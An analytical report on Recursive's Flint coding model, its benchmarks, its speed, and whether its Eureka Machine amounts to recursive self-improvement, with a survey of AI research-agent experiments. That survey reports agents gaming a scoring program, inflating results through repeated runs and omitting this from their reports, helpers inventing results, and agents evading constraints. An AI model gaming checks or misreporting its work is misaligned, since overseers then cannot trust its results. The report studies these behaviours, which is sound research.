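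Flint 1.1 scores 15 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro v2 than on SWE-Bench Verified, even though Pro began as a harder alternative to Verified. Version 2 may contain easier tasks, or Recursive's training data may resemble its tasks more closely than Verified's. Verified may also have tests that reject some correct repairs, which would keep every model's score well below 100%. Because of this uncertainty, a score of 90% doesn't mean that Flint can fix nine out of ten bugs in a programmer's own project. Comparing several models on the same benchmark is more informative.

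### Speed compared with other models

Recursive measured Flint's speed at short contexts as about 131 tokens a second on an M4 Pro and 156 on an RTX Spark with 64 gigabytes of memory. It says Flint is up to twice as fast as similar models and more than five times as fast as dense models with 25 to 40 billion parameters.

An independent measurement makes the comparison with dense models plausible. *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting* (Bartlett, 2026) reports about 44 tokens a second for a 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card with 936 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. If the model's weights averaged 4.5 bits, the card read about 670 gigabytes a second, or 71% of its rated bandwidth. At the same percentage of its own rated bandwidth, an M4 Pro would run the model at about 13 tokens a second, a tenth of Flint's reported speed.

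Recursive's figure of "five times" may be lower because its sessions were 128,000 tokens long, and Flint probably loses a larger share of its speed at that length than a dense model does.

The claim about similar models is harder to assess, and newer competitors have appeared since Recursive made it. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*, also by Bartlett, covers a mixture-of-experts model released on 3 December. The model has about 3 billion active parameters and produced about 127 tokens a second on the RTX 3090. Flint's reported speed on a laptop is slightly higher, although the laptop has less than a third of the card's memory bandwidth.

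Reading 3 billion weights at 4.5 bits each should take the RTX 3090 about 1.8 milliseconds, but each token took 7.9. The remaining 6.1 milliseconds went to other work, compared with about 2.5 for Flint on the M4 Pro. This difference is consistent with Recursive's specialised kernels having removed much of the usual overhead. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the chips differ and Bartlett kept an 11.5-gigabyte part of the Qwen model in ordinary system memory.

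Recursive's figures also leave out the time the model takes to read its prompt. This can be most of the wait when a programmer uses a coding harness, because the harness sends long instructions and files with the request. In *Nine coding harnesses vs. your laptop*, nasutton reports from experience that users may wait minutes for any response. nasutton developed a harness for a Qwen model on Apple chips and so has a stake in the subject, but the arithmetic supports the point.

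If a harness sends 20,000 tokens and the laptop reads 1,000 a second, Flint takes 20 seconds to read them and then a little over two seconds to write a 300-token answer. Doubling its writing speed would save about one second out of 22. Later requests can be much faster if the software stores the keys and values for text it has already read, but a user who switches between projects would still wait while Flint reads each new set of files.

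### An outside test

Few outsiders have published measurements of Flint, but it appears on SvelteBench, a public leaderboard for writing web components with the Svelte framework. The October list has 246 entries, including a 4-bit version of Flint that the tester ran locally with Ollama. The table compares this version with three other compressed models that the tester also ran with Ollama. The entry for Inkling-2-Mini, a mixture of experts with 26 billion parameters, comes from the December edition of SvelteBench.

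| Model | Score | Tokens per second | Tokens per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | 92.2% | 27.6 | 1,726 | 1 min 3 s |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (dense) | 93.3% | 9.1 | 5,175 | 9 min 27 s |
| Gemma 4 31B (dense) | 93.3% | 3.6 | 603 | 2 min 48 s |
| Inkling-2-Mini | 94.4% | 12.3 | 1,526 | 2 min 4 s |

The differences in score are too small to rank these models. Most scores on the leaderboard are multiples of one-ninetieth, which suggests 90 attempts per model. Flint would then have succeeded 83 times, the two dense models 84 times and Inkling-2-Mini 85 times. Flint's score would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so chance could easily account for a difference of one or two successes.

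The benchmark is also too easy to separate strong models. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model that runs in Anthropic's data centres, scores the same as the two dense models in the table. Laguna XS.2, from the Laguna family that Flint beat in Recursive's charts, scores 95.6%, with three more successes than Flint. That doesn't contradict Recursive's results, because the gap is small, the tasks are different and the tester used a hosted copy of Laguna.

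Hosted copies may run at higher precision, which can make a large difference. Gemma 4 31B scores 100% through Google's service but 93.3% in the compressed local version. Inkling-2-Mini falls from 97.8% to 94.4%. Testing the 16-bit Flint on the same tasks would show how much of Flint's gap to the best hosted models comes from compression.

Flint's 27.6 tokens a second is about a fifth of the speed that Recursive measured on the M4 Pro. The leaderboard doesn't list the tester's hardware, but Gemma's result allows a rough estimate of its memory speed. Gemma is a dense model with 31 billion parameters, so at about 4.7 bits per weight it has to read about 18 gigabytes from memory for each token. At 3.6 tokens a second, that is about 66 gigabytes a second, a quarter of what an M4 Pro can supply. If the tester used the same machine for both models, slow memory could explain most of the difference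 from Recursive's figure, and Ollama's general-purpose kernels could explain some of the rest.

On this evidence, Flint was about eight times as fast as Gemma but only three times as fast as Qwen. The Qwen version uses multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding. It generated 9.1 tokens a second, more than twice the four or so that a dense 27-billion-parameter model would normally generate at 66 gigabytes a second. Dense models gain more from multi-token prediction than mixtures of experts do, so Recursive's "five times" may overstate Flint's lead over a dense model that uses it.

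The time a model takes to finish depends as much on the number of tokens in its answer as on how fast it generates them. Qwen took nine times as long as Flint because it was slower and also wrote three times as much. Flint was almost eight times as fast as Gemma, but Gemma took less than three times as long because its answers were much shorter. For a programmer waiting for a result, time per completed task would be a better measure than tokens per second.

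### What went wrong and what changed in Flint 1.1

Recursive had released Flint 1.1 by 3 December, six weeks after the original. Co-founder Josh Tobin said the first version made errors when calling tools and sometimes spent too long thinking. Flint 1.1 keeps the same pretrained base and adds new post-training, so Recursive could address both problems without repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage.

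A tool call is a structured message in which the model names a tool, such as one that opens a file, and supplies its arguments. The harness can't carry out the call if the name or format is wrong. Even rare errors add up over a long task. If tasks take 50 calls each and 2% of calls fail, 64% of tasks will contain at least one failure. With a failure rate of 0.4%, the share falls to 18%. The model can often correct itself after an error message, but that takes time and fills up its context.

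Each harness has its own tools and formats, so a model that has practised with only a few may do badly with others. Recursive's 200-task test used six set-ups: the harnesses Pi, Claude Code, Cline and Codex, and two versions of mini-swe-agent. One version used the usual names for the tools' arguments. The other used new names, so a model that had only memorised the usual ones would fail there. Local Model Watch reports that Flint 1.1 solved between 91.0% and 93.5% of the tasks in every set-up, and that at most 0.4% of its tool calls could not be executed.

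The range corresponds to 182 to 187 solved tasks. Chance alone could produce that spread, so it isn't evidence that Flint 1.1's performance depends on which of these six harnesses it uses. The improvement over the original, from an average of 81.6% to 92.0%, is much too large to be due to chance.

The share of failed tasks fell by more than half across the six set-ups, from 18.4% to 8.0%, but by only about a sixth on SWE-Bench Pro v2, from 10.3% to 8.5%. Recursive ran Pro v2 in mini-swe-agent, a harness in which the original Flint already did well. The tasks differ, but the new post-training most likely helped mainly by letting Flint use its existing coding ability in more harnesses. Programmers who ran the original in other harnesses may have had worse results than its launch scores suggested.

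Excessive thinking is a known side effect of reinforcement learning. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, report "overthinking and excessive self-verification" in a coding model from the company Cognition. They too applied new post-training to an existing pretrained model. One likely cause is that a reward for passing tests favours extra checking whenever it raises the chance of success even slightly, unless the developers also penalise length.

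The problem is not fully solved in Flint 1.1. According to Local Model Watch, the model card for Flint 1.1 warns that long reasoning can use up the output limit before the model finishes its answer. For difficult problems, the card recommends allowing at least 32,768 tokens, including the reasoning. Generating that many tokens would take more than four minutes at Recursive's short-context speed on an M4 Pro, and about 20 minutes at the speed in the Svelte test.

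The model card details reported by Local Model Watch do not credit the Eureka Machine with this revision. The system could have diagnosed the failed calls, generated practice tasks or tuned the rewards. But two of the co-founders also specialised in post-training, and developers of coding models routinely fix tool calls after release. Either way, the improvement shows that Recursive can respond quickly to problems.

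### What a good model shows about how it was made

If the Eureka Machine had chosen a poor architecture or damaged Flint by compressing the output layer, the model's scores would probably have been much lower. The results therefore suggest that the system's work didn't prevent Flint from being a good coding model, but they are much weaker evidence of how much the system contributed.

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a result should change someone's mind:

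new odds = old odds × P(result if the system did most of the work) / P(result if people did most of the work).

Suppose someone starts with a 25% belief that the system did most of the work, which is odds of 1 to 3. They think the chance of getting a model this good was 60% if the system did most of the work and 50% if people did. The ratio of those chances is 1.2, so Flint's scores should raise the odds to 1.2 to 3, or a belief of about 29%. Even a very high score would change their belief little if it were about equally likely either way.

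Other developers' models suggest that the ratio for coding ability is close to one. Gemma, Laguna and Inkling-2-Mini perform about as well as Flint on the Svelte tasks, and their developers didn't have the Eureka Machine, though they may have used AI tools of their own. Willison's *Ornith-1.0* describes another rival, a 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts from DeepReinforce. Willison ran a 20-gigabyte version locally with the Pi harness and found that it handled many tool calls well. DeepReinforce built the Ornith models on existing pretrained ones, so it avoided much of the work that Recursive did from scratch. Even so, developers can build a good local coding model without Recursive's system.

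Flint's speed is better evidence for the system's role. Recursive had no specialists in Nvidia kernels when it ran its June tests, and Flint needed unusually fast code for both Nvidia and Apple chips. If such a team had a 60% chance of reaching these speeds with the system and a 20% chance without it, the ratio would be three, and the same person's belief that the system did most of the kernel work would rise from 25% to 50%. These percentages are illustrative. The team could have hired specialists or used ordinary coding assistants over the summer.

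Recursive used one harness for both SWE-Bench tests and another for Terminal-Bench, so its launch benchmarks could easily have missed the original model's weakness in unfamiliar harnesses. A search guided by those scores would have been unlikely to fix it. People relying on the same scores could have made the same mistake, so the weakness points to a gap in the measurements but doesn't show whether people or an AI system optimized the model.

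Comparing Flint with another finished model can't isolate the system's contribution either. Qwen 4 35B-A3B has roughly the same number of total and active parameters as the design from which the Eureka Machine started its architecture search. But if Flint outperformed it, the reason could be Flint's data, its post-training or the amount of computing used to build it. Only comparing the same team's work with and without the system would isolate the system's effect.

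The post-training for Flint 1.1 would suit such a comparison, because it started from a fixed base model and Recursive could score the result on 200 tasks in six set-ups. Engineers who had seen the system's ideas could reuse them when working without it. To prevent this, Recursive could have the team work without the system first, or split its engineers into two groups of similar skill that don't share results until both have finished.

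## Other experiments on AI systems that do AI research

Other groups have run experiments on AI research agents and published the designs. Their agents did well when a program could score each attempt with little compute. They did much worse when they also had to judge which ideas and evidence mattered. Building a model like Flint involves both kinds of work.

### Searches for better training methods

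The published system most similar to the Eureka Machine comes from Stanford University. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that proposes ideas, implements them and learns from the results. Chenglei Si now works at Recursive, and the team thanked Recursive's co-founder Yuandong Tian for discussions, though the two systems may share no code.

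In the Stanford system, a language model proposes ideas in plain English and writes the code for them. Other programs run the experiments on whatever chips are free and return the scores. After the first batch, half of the new ideas combine or vary earlier ones that beat the starting code, and the other half must differ from what the system has already tried. The share of combinations and variations grows in later batches.

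The team ran this search separately with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In the post-training task, the system had to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model better at math within a fixed training time. The starting code used GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and the model trained with it solved 48.0% of the problems set aside for scoring. The search with Sonnet reached 69.4% by removing two of GRPO's usual safeguards and tuning the settings. The best student in a Stanford course that worked on the same task reached 68.8%. The search picked its winner from 500 ideas using that same score, so its 0.6-point lead doesn't show that it did better than the student.

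The pretraining task was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The starting code took 35.9 minutes to reach the target loss, and the best solution, found with Opus, took 19.7, but human contestants had already brought the time down to 2.1 minutes. A weak baseline could also have exaggerated the reduction in training steps that Recursive reports for compression.

Most of the ideas in the Stanford search didn't help. Whichever model proposed them, ideas that changed the algorithm did worse on average than the starting code in both tasks. The search was still practical because a pretraining trial took only 25 minutes on eight chips. At that speed, 800 trials need about 2,700 chip-hours, or about $8,000 at $3 an hour. With the same success rate, the search would have been impractical if each trial had taken a week.

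Longer searches didn't reliably produce better results either. Only Opus kept improving over the ten rounds, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early. Si and colleagues also tried training a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas by rewarding it for good experimental results. Its ideas improved on average, but its best ones didn't, because it learned to repeat simple changes that were likely to run. By the end of the pretraining version of this experiment, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were variants of the same two.

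### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic chose a problem with a less obvious solution. A weak model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (a − w) / (s − w),

where w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and a is its accuracy after training with the method under test. If w were 60% and s were 80%, recovering 0.23 of the gap would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and recovering 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

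Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 within five days. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, including computing. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the researchers only tuned existing methods and would have worked 112 hours between them at eight hours a day each. At about $22 an hour, 100 agents could work day and night for four months for about $6.3 million, or about 1% of the $650 million that Recursive raised. Trials on larger models would add to the cost.

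People influenced the result by giving each agent a different, loosely worded research direction, a contribution that their working hours don't measure. The agents did much better with these directions. Without them, they soon converged on a few approaches. More detailed instructions made the results worse, and agents that followed a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that planned their own work. If Recursive's researchers gave their system similar directions, they share the credit for what it found.

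The agents also raised their scores in ways the researchers had not foreseen. They could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, and each answer was one of two labels. An agent could work out the correct label by changing a single answer and watching whether the score rose or fell. Others tried many random seeds and built on those that scored best by luck. In a test on judging computer code, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed the problem they were supposed to solve.

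The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data outside the original dataset, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the 0.5-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly, but the result shows that an idea that succeeds on small models can still need a lot of work.

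### Epoch AI's test of invention

In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported the first results of InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, Owen and Bye used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had no internet access and ran on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than the Stanford pretraining search needed.

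Fable 5 produced no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying methods it already had access to. Sol's technique also slowed training considerably. At similar training times, and counting only the part of the method that the task allowed, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their working notes show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye therefore had to check every result themselves, which reduces the time an agent saves. This experiment suggests that the Eureka Machine needs its checks for luck and reward hacks.

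Knowing about SDPO wasn't enough for the models to match it either. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably learned about SDPO in training, but they still scored below the original method. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. A new employee who understood a method but couldn't yet tell a bad idea from a badly tuned one might get a similar result.

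InnovationEval has so far compared agents with only one human invention. Fable 5 may also be a poor guide to Anthropic's strongest systems, because the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues ran the experiment furthest from automatic scoring. In July, they reported giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asking people who wrote those papers to grade the results, a method they call shadow evaluation. Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a model that makes predictions from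 tables has become less accurate on new data.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each run lasted up to six days and had $3,000 for model use and a separate GPU budget. The agents searched the literature, fixed faults on rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People repaired a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but the agents did all the research engineering.

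The human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the personality traits paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6. They found the agents' early hypotheses sensible and similar to their own first ideas. The problems came later, and Kirgis and colleagues identify five causes.

**The agents showed poor judgement about what counts as good research.** They tested promising ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the failures as findings. After a few signals inside the table model didn't work, one agent concluded that none could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

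The agents responded uncreatively to problems. They could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers found many of the weaknesses that the human experts later raised. But the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, even though the papers needed better experiments.

**Failure to abandon a bad approach.** The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left but never started over with a new one. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a separate catalogue of 45 failure patterns, includes a similar case in which an agent running Qwen 3.7 Max noticed an alternative while planning, dismissed it and kept its original framing.

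The agents used their time and money poorly. Both runs spent less than half of the $3,000 budget. The agent studying personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. It could check its remaining time and budget at any time, but didn't use them to improve a paper that its own reviewing program had rejected.

As the runs went on, the agents ignored rules that they had acknowledged at the start. Both final papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and one agent never used the best reviewing tool available to it. Long projects fill a model's context, and the harness then has to shorten the record of earlier work, so the model can stop following old instructions.

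GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model in a different harness (Codex), had most of the same problems when it worked on the alarm question. Its experiments were too small, and it made no new contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost nothing for writing the paper.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves and might have preferred their own approach. The core team acknowledges that some of its members publicly doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases could affect a close decision, but the agents' own reviewing program did not accept any draft either.

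### Measuring acceleration inside Anthropic

Experiments on isolated tasks can't show how much AI helps a company whose researchers use it every day. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying this. It examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main evidence was an index Anthropic uses to track its models' abilities. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

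The estimate depends a good deal on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the result to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

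METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence it had to omit. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have settled the question.

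A twofold acceleration doesn't mean that AI did most of the research. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without it, and AI multiplied that pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67. In a simple model where progress depends only on how quickly the staff get through their work, AI could produce this speed-up by instantly doing a share f of the work, where

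1 / (1 − f) = 1.67.

This gives f = 40%, which leaves people with 60% of the original work. The real share could be higher, because researchers also wait for experiments to finish, and doing their other tasks faster doesn't shorten that wait. But a company can develop models much faster with AI while its staff still do a great deal of the work.

### Where the evidence conflicts

METR's findings seem hard to reconcile with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed. One explanation is that researchers at Anthropic can avoid several of the five failures because they don't need to hand over whole projects. They can choose the question, give an agent the engineering and stop it when an approach looks hopeless. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI could speed up research even if it can't do open-ended projects by itself. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, which agents do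 best, and its data covered Anthropic's unreleased models.

The results also conflict on execution. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering, while Epoch's agents couldn't match SDPO even when given its description. Getting an experiment to run without errors is easier than getting a method to work as well as it did for its inventors, which requires finding out why a first attempt fell short. In Flint's case, an agent that can write working distillation code may still need help finding out why the compressed model got worse.

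The studies also had different results on cheating. Epoch found agents exploiting the measurements, as did Wen and colleagues, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. In the Kirgis study, agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and a supervising agent caught five cases in which its helpers had invented or misrepresented results. The tasks may explain the difference, since an expert's opinion of a paper is harder to inflate than a numerical score. If so, the risk of cheating at Recursive was greatest at the stages scored numerically, which are also the stages where an automated system works best.

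These results can go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress on tasks relevant to AI research, and the Stanford experiments used models from 2025. The tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues are more relevant to Flint because they used models from around the time Recursive was building it. The Eureka Machine may also have had stronger models, a better harness and far more computing power.

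### What this implies for each stage of Flint

The table sorts the stages of Flint's development by how easily a program could score the work and how long a useful trial might take. The times are rough estimates because Recursive hasn't published its own.

| Stage | What a program can measure | Time for a useful trial | Support from other experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Speed and correct output | Seconds to minutes | Strong |
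| Infrastructure | Tokens processed per second | Minutes to hours | Strong |
| Compression | Size, speed and lost accuracy | Hours | Strong |
| Optimizer and training recipe | Loss of a small model | Minutes to days | Strong for small models, weak for the full run |
| Architecture | Speed, and loss of small models | Hours to days | Strong for the search, weak for the projection |
| Data | Loss and benchmark scores of small models | About a day | Mixed |
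| Post-training | Share of tasks solved | Hours to days | Mixed |
| Goals and evaluation | Very little before release | Weeks or months | Weak |

The other experiments make Recursive's account of its kernel and compression work easy to believe. A system can try a compression recipe, measure how much worse the model gets, and then try another, much as the Stanford system did with training methods. Combining known techniques such as quantization and distillation also seems no harder than what the Stanford and Anthropic agents did. The work Recursive describes in these stages doesn't require abilities that other systems lacked, though this doesn't prove that the Eureka Machine worked without help.

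The difficult step for architecture and training recipes is projecting from small models to a large one. Si and colleagues didn't test whether their discoveries transfer to larger models, and the method Anthropic tried at production scale brought no clear gain. Recursive's researchers therefore had good reason to review the projection for Flint, even if the system had made a recommendation.

Data and post-training are harder to assess, because their measurements leave out some of what users want. Wen's agents found patterns in the mathematics data that gave away likely answers, so there is a real risk that a system will choose data to suit a benchmark. In post-training, the Stanford search improved greatly on a simple starting method, while Epoch's agents improved little on a strong one. Recursive had post-training experts, so its starting methods were probably good and hard to improve.

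OpenAI made a similar claim in July, when it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page technical report on GPT-5.6 doesn't mention this contribution. As with Flint, outsiders can't tell how much of the work the AI did.

The experiments give least support to the idea that a system could have set Flint's goals or designed its evaluation. Every successful agent worked towards a score that people had chosen, and people had to find and fix the loopholes in it. Wen and colleagues, who work on alignment, expect the main bottleneck in their field to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If that also holds for building models, a small team could hand most of Flint's experiments to the Eureka Machine and still have plenty of difficult work left in designing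 evaluations.

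## Whether building Flint counts as AI improving itself

Five months before Flint came out, Richard Socher set a high standard for what counts as self-improving AI in an interview, *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (Brandom, 2026). He said people can already ask AI to make a letter or a machine learning system better, but he called that "just improvement." In recursive self-improvement (RSI), he said, the entire process of ideation, implementation and validation would be automatic, and the AI would apply it to itself.

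By that standard, Recursive's account of Flint describes improvement. The Eureka Machine helped a team of people make a separate AI model.

### Definitions

The idea of AI improving itself goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) dates the first concrete algorithms to Schmidhuber's own diploma thesis.

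*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wen (2026), counts gains as recursive self-improvement only if they make the system better at producing later gains. A system that finds a thousand faster kernels but is no better at finding kernels afterwards has only optimized repeatedly. According to the survey, some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but only in limited settings, and no study has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

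Other definitions are much stricter or looser. Schmidhuber thinks full RSI will also need hardware that improves itself. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* counts AI speeding up AI research in general as an early stage of recursive improvement. Flint easily meets this looser definition, but so does any model whose developers used a good coding assistant.

Socher gave a more detailed definition in the July talk on Recursive's first results. A truly self-improving system would recognise its own shortcomings, have access to everything from its pretraining to its harnesses, and update all of it in its next version. Socher called this "self-awareness", though the description covers finding and fixing faults, not consciousness. Socher said that using such a system to improve a small outside model was a milestone but "not actual RSI".

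Building Flint would come closer to self-improvement if Flint now worked inside the Eureka Machine, if the discoveries made for Flint sped up work on the next model, or if the system had changed how it searches. Flint is far larger than the models in the June tests, but its size alone doesn't make building it self-improvement.

### Does Flint run inside the Eureka Machine?

The system couldn't have used Flint in the June tests, because Flint didn't exist yet. In its later account of building Flint, Recursive still doesn't name the language models inside the system.

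Flint would be a poor choice for planning research, since it needs more guidance than larger models. It could still be useful for writing code that is cheap to test. Suppose a large model costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, while Flint costs 10 cents and succeeds 2% of the time. If each test costs 5 cents, as it might for a kernel, a success costs about $17 with the large model and $7.50 with Flint. If each test is a $50 training run, a success costs about $183 with the large model and $2,505 with Flint.

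Running Flint inside the Eureka Machine would make the process recursive only if the system then did better research than it had with the model Flint replaced. If the Eureka Machine depends on models from other companies, it may improve mainly when those companies release new ones. Those improvements would be useful to Recursive, but the system wouldn't have produced them itself.

### Do the discoveries speed up the next model?

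At the end of the launch post, Recursive calls Flint "our starting point" and says it is building "a research process that improves with each model it produces". That aim is close to Wen's test, but one model isn't enough to show whether Recursive has achieved it. Flint 1.1 doesn't count as a second case because it uses the same pretrained base.

Some of the discoveries should be easier to reuse than others. The system tailored its Apple kernels to Flint and to laptop chips, so they won't speed up training in a data centre. Better training infrastructure could shorten every later run, and the compression method could probably work on another model after some adjustment.

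Reusing discoveries isn't enough for recursion, though. Suppose Flint took four months and its discoveries cut the next project to three. If every later project also takes three months, Recursive has gained a better set of tools once. In a recursive process, each model would shorten the next project again. With a 25% cut each time, the projects would take 4, 3, 2.25 and 1.7 months, and even an endless series of them would fit into

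4 / (1 − 0.75) = 16 months.

This is the arithmetic behind an intelligence explosion, but it fails if part of the work can't get faster. If one month of each project goes to a training run that the discoveries don't shorten, the projects take 4, 3.25 and 2.7 months, and no later project takes less than one month.

### Does the system change its own search method?

The Eureka Machine uses its results to choose the next experiment, but it can do that without changing its method. For example, a program that always uses half its computing power to test variations of its best result will run different experiments every day while following the same rule. To improve its method, the program would have to rewrite that rule and check whether the new one finds improvements faster.

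That check takes a lot of computation because each measurement requires a whole search. If a search needs 500 trials, running two methods five times each takes 5,000 trials. A thousand chips could finish those in about 25 minutes if each trial took five minutes, but they would need more than five days for trials of data mixtures that take 27 hours each. A system could therefore learn to search for better training code much sooner than it could learn to search for better data.

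Recursive intends the system to change itself. In its May statement, GV described a system that would write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. One of Socher's July slides on how to build the Eureka Machine reads "It has to build itself." But Recursive's June post describes a system that automates research "for a target objective", and the company's account of Flint describes changes to the model and the software around it, not to the Eureka Machine.

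A forecast by co-founder Jeff Clune also suggests that the company hadn't built self-improving AI by the summer. In July, when work on Flint had probably begun, Clune put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five, as Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* He knew the Eureka Machine well and evidently didn't think it counted as self-improving AI yet.

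### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Clune and four Recursive employees had already worked on a system that did change itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own code, and each new version is scored on a benchmark. The system keeps a lineage of variants, so it can build on more than one of them. Its score on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

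The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel Machine, Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Such proofs are very hard to construct, so the Darwin version tries each change and measures the result, much as natural selection works on variation.

Rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at repairing software should also get better at rewriting itself. Improvements to the agent's code could therefore help it make further improvements. But the underlying language model stayed fixed, so the agent could give itself better tools and procedures but couldn't train itself to reason better. People had also chosen the benchmark used to measure its progress.

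Flint is almost the reverse case. The Eureka Machine helped produce a model with new weights, but Recursive hasn't shown that the work made the Eureka Machine better. Full RSI in Socher's sense would need the system to both rewrite its own code and train the model it runs on.

A rising benchmark score also doesn't prove that a system has become better at improving itself. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that developed the Darwin Gödel Machine with researchers at the University of British Columbia, says its work on self-improving systems has produced changes that pass benchmarks but fail in real use. It has also seen agents find shortcuts around their constraints.

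### Automation or hiring

Co-founder Tim Shi is betting that laboratories that automate research will make faster progress than those that hire researchers. Socher argued for this in the July talk, using the writer Stanisław Lem's point that science keeps dividing into more specialties, so fewer people are available for each one. A company can't quickly hire a thousand experts in a narrow field, but it can run a thousand copies of a program if it has enough computing power. GV says Recursive's first goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs".

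Faster growth can also overcome a large head start. Suppose an established laboratory is four times as productive as an automated rival and improves by 1% a month through hiring. If the rival improves by 5% a month, it catches up in about three years. The rival would have to sustain that pace through repeated gains, which Flint doesn't yet provide evidence for. Established laboratories can also automate, and METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic already does, with far more staff and computing power than Recursive has. Shi's argument therefore supports automating research more than it supports expecting a small startup to win.

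Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak in June that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. Yang sees checking the results as the bigger obstacle. If a system can't tell whether its new version is better, the process may stop after one round. The Eureka Machine's success in testing kernels doesn't show that it could judge an entire new research system.

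Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, think removing people is the wrong goal. They propose building AI that works with human researchers from the first idea to the experiment, so that both get better at research. They consider this safer and more achievable than self-improvement. On their view, a "small team of people and agents" would be a good permanent way to build models, not just a stage before full automation.

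### What the "self" is

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Here it could be Flint, the Eureka Machine or Recursive as a whole. Flint didn't improve itself, since it was the product. The Eureka Machine may have improved, but Recursive hasn't shown that it did. The company probably got better at building models, but that "self" includes its staff, and by that standard any company that learns from its work would be improving itself.

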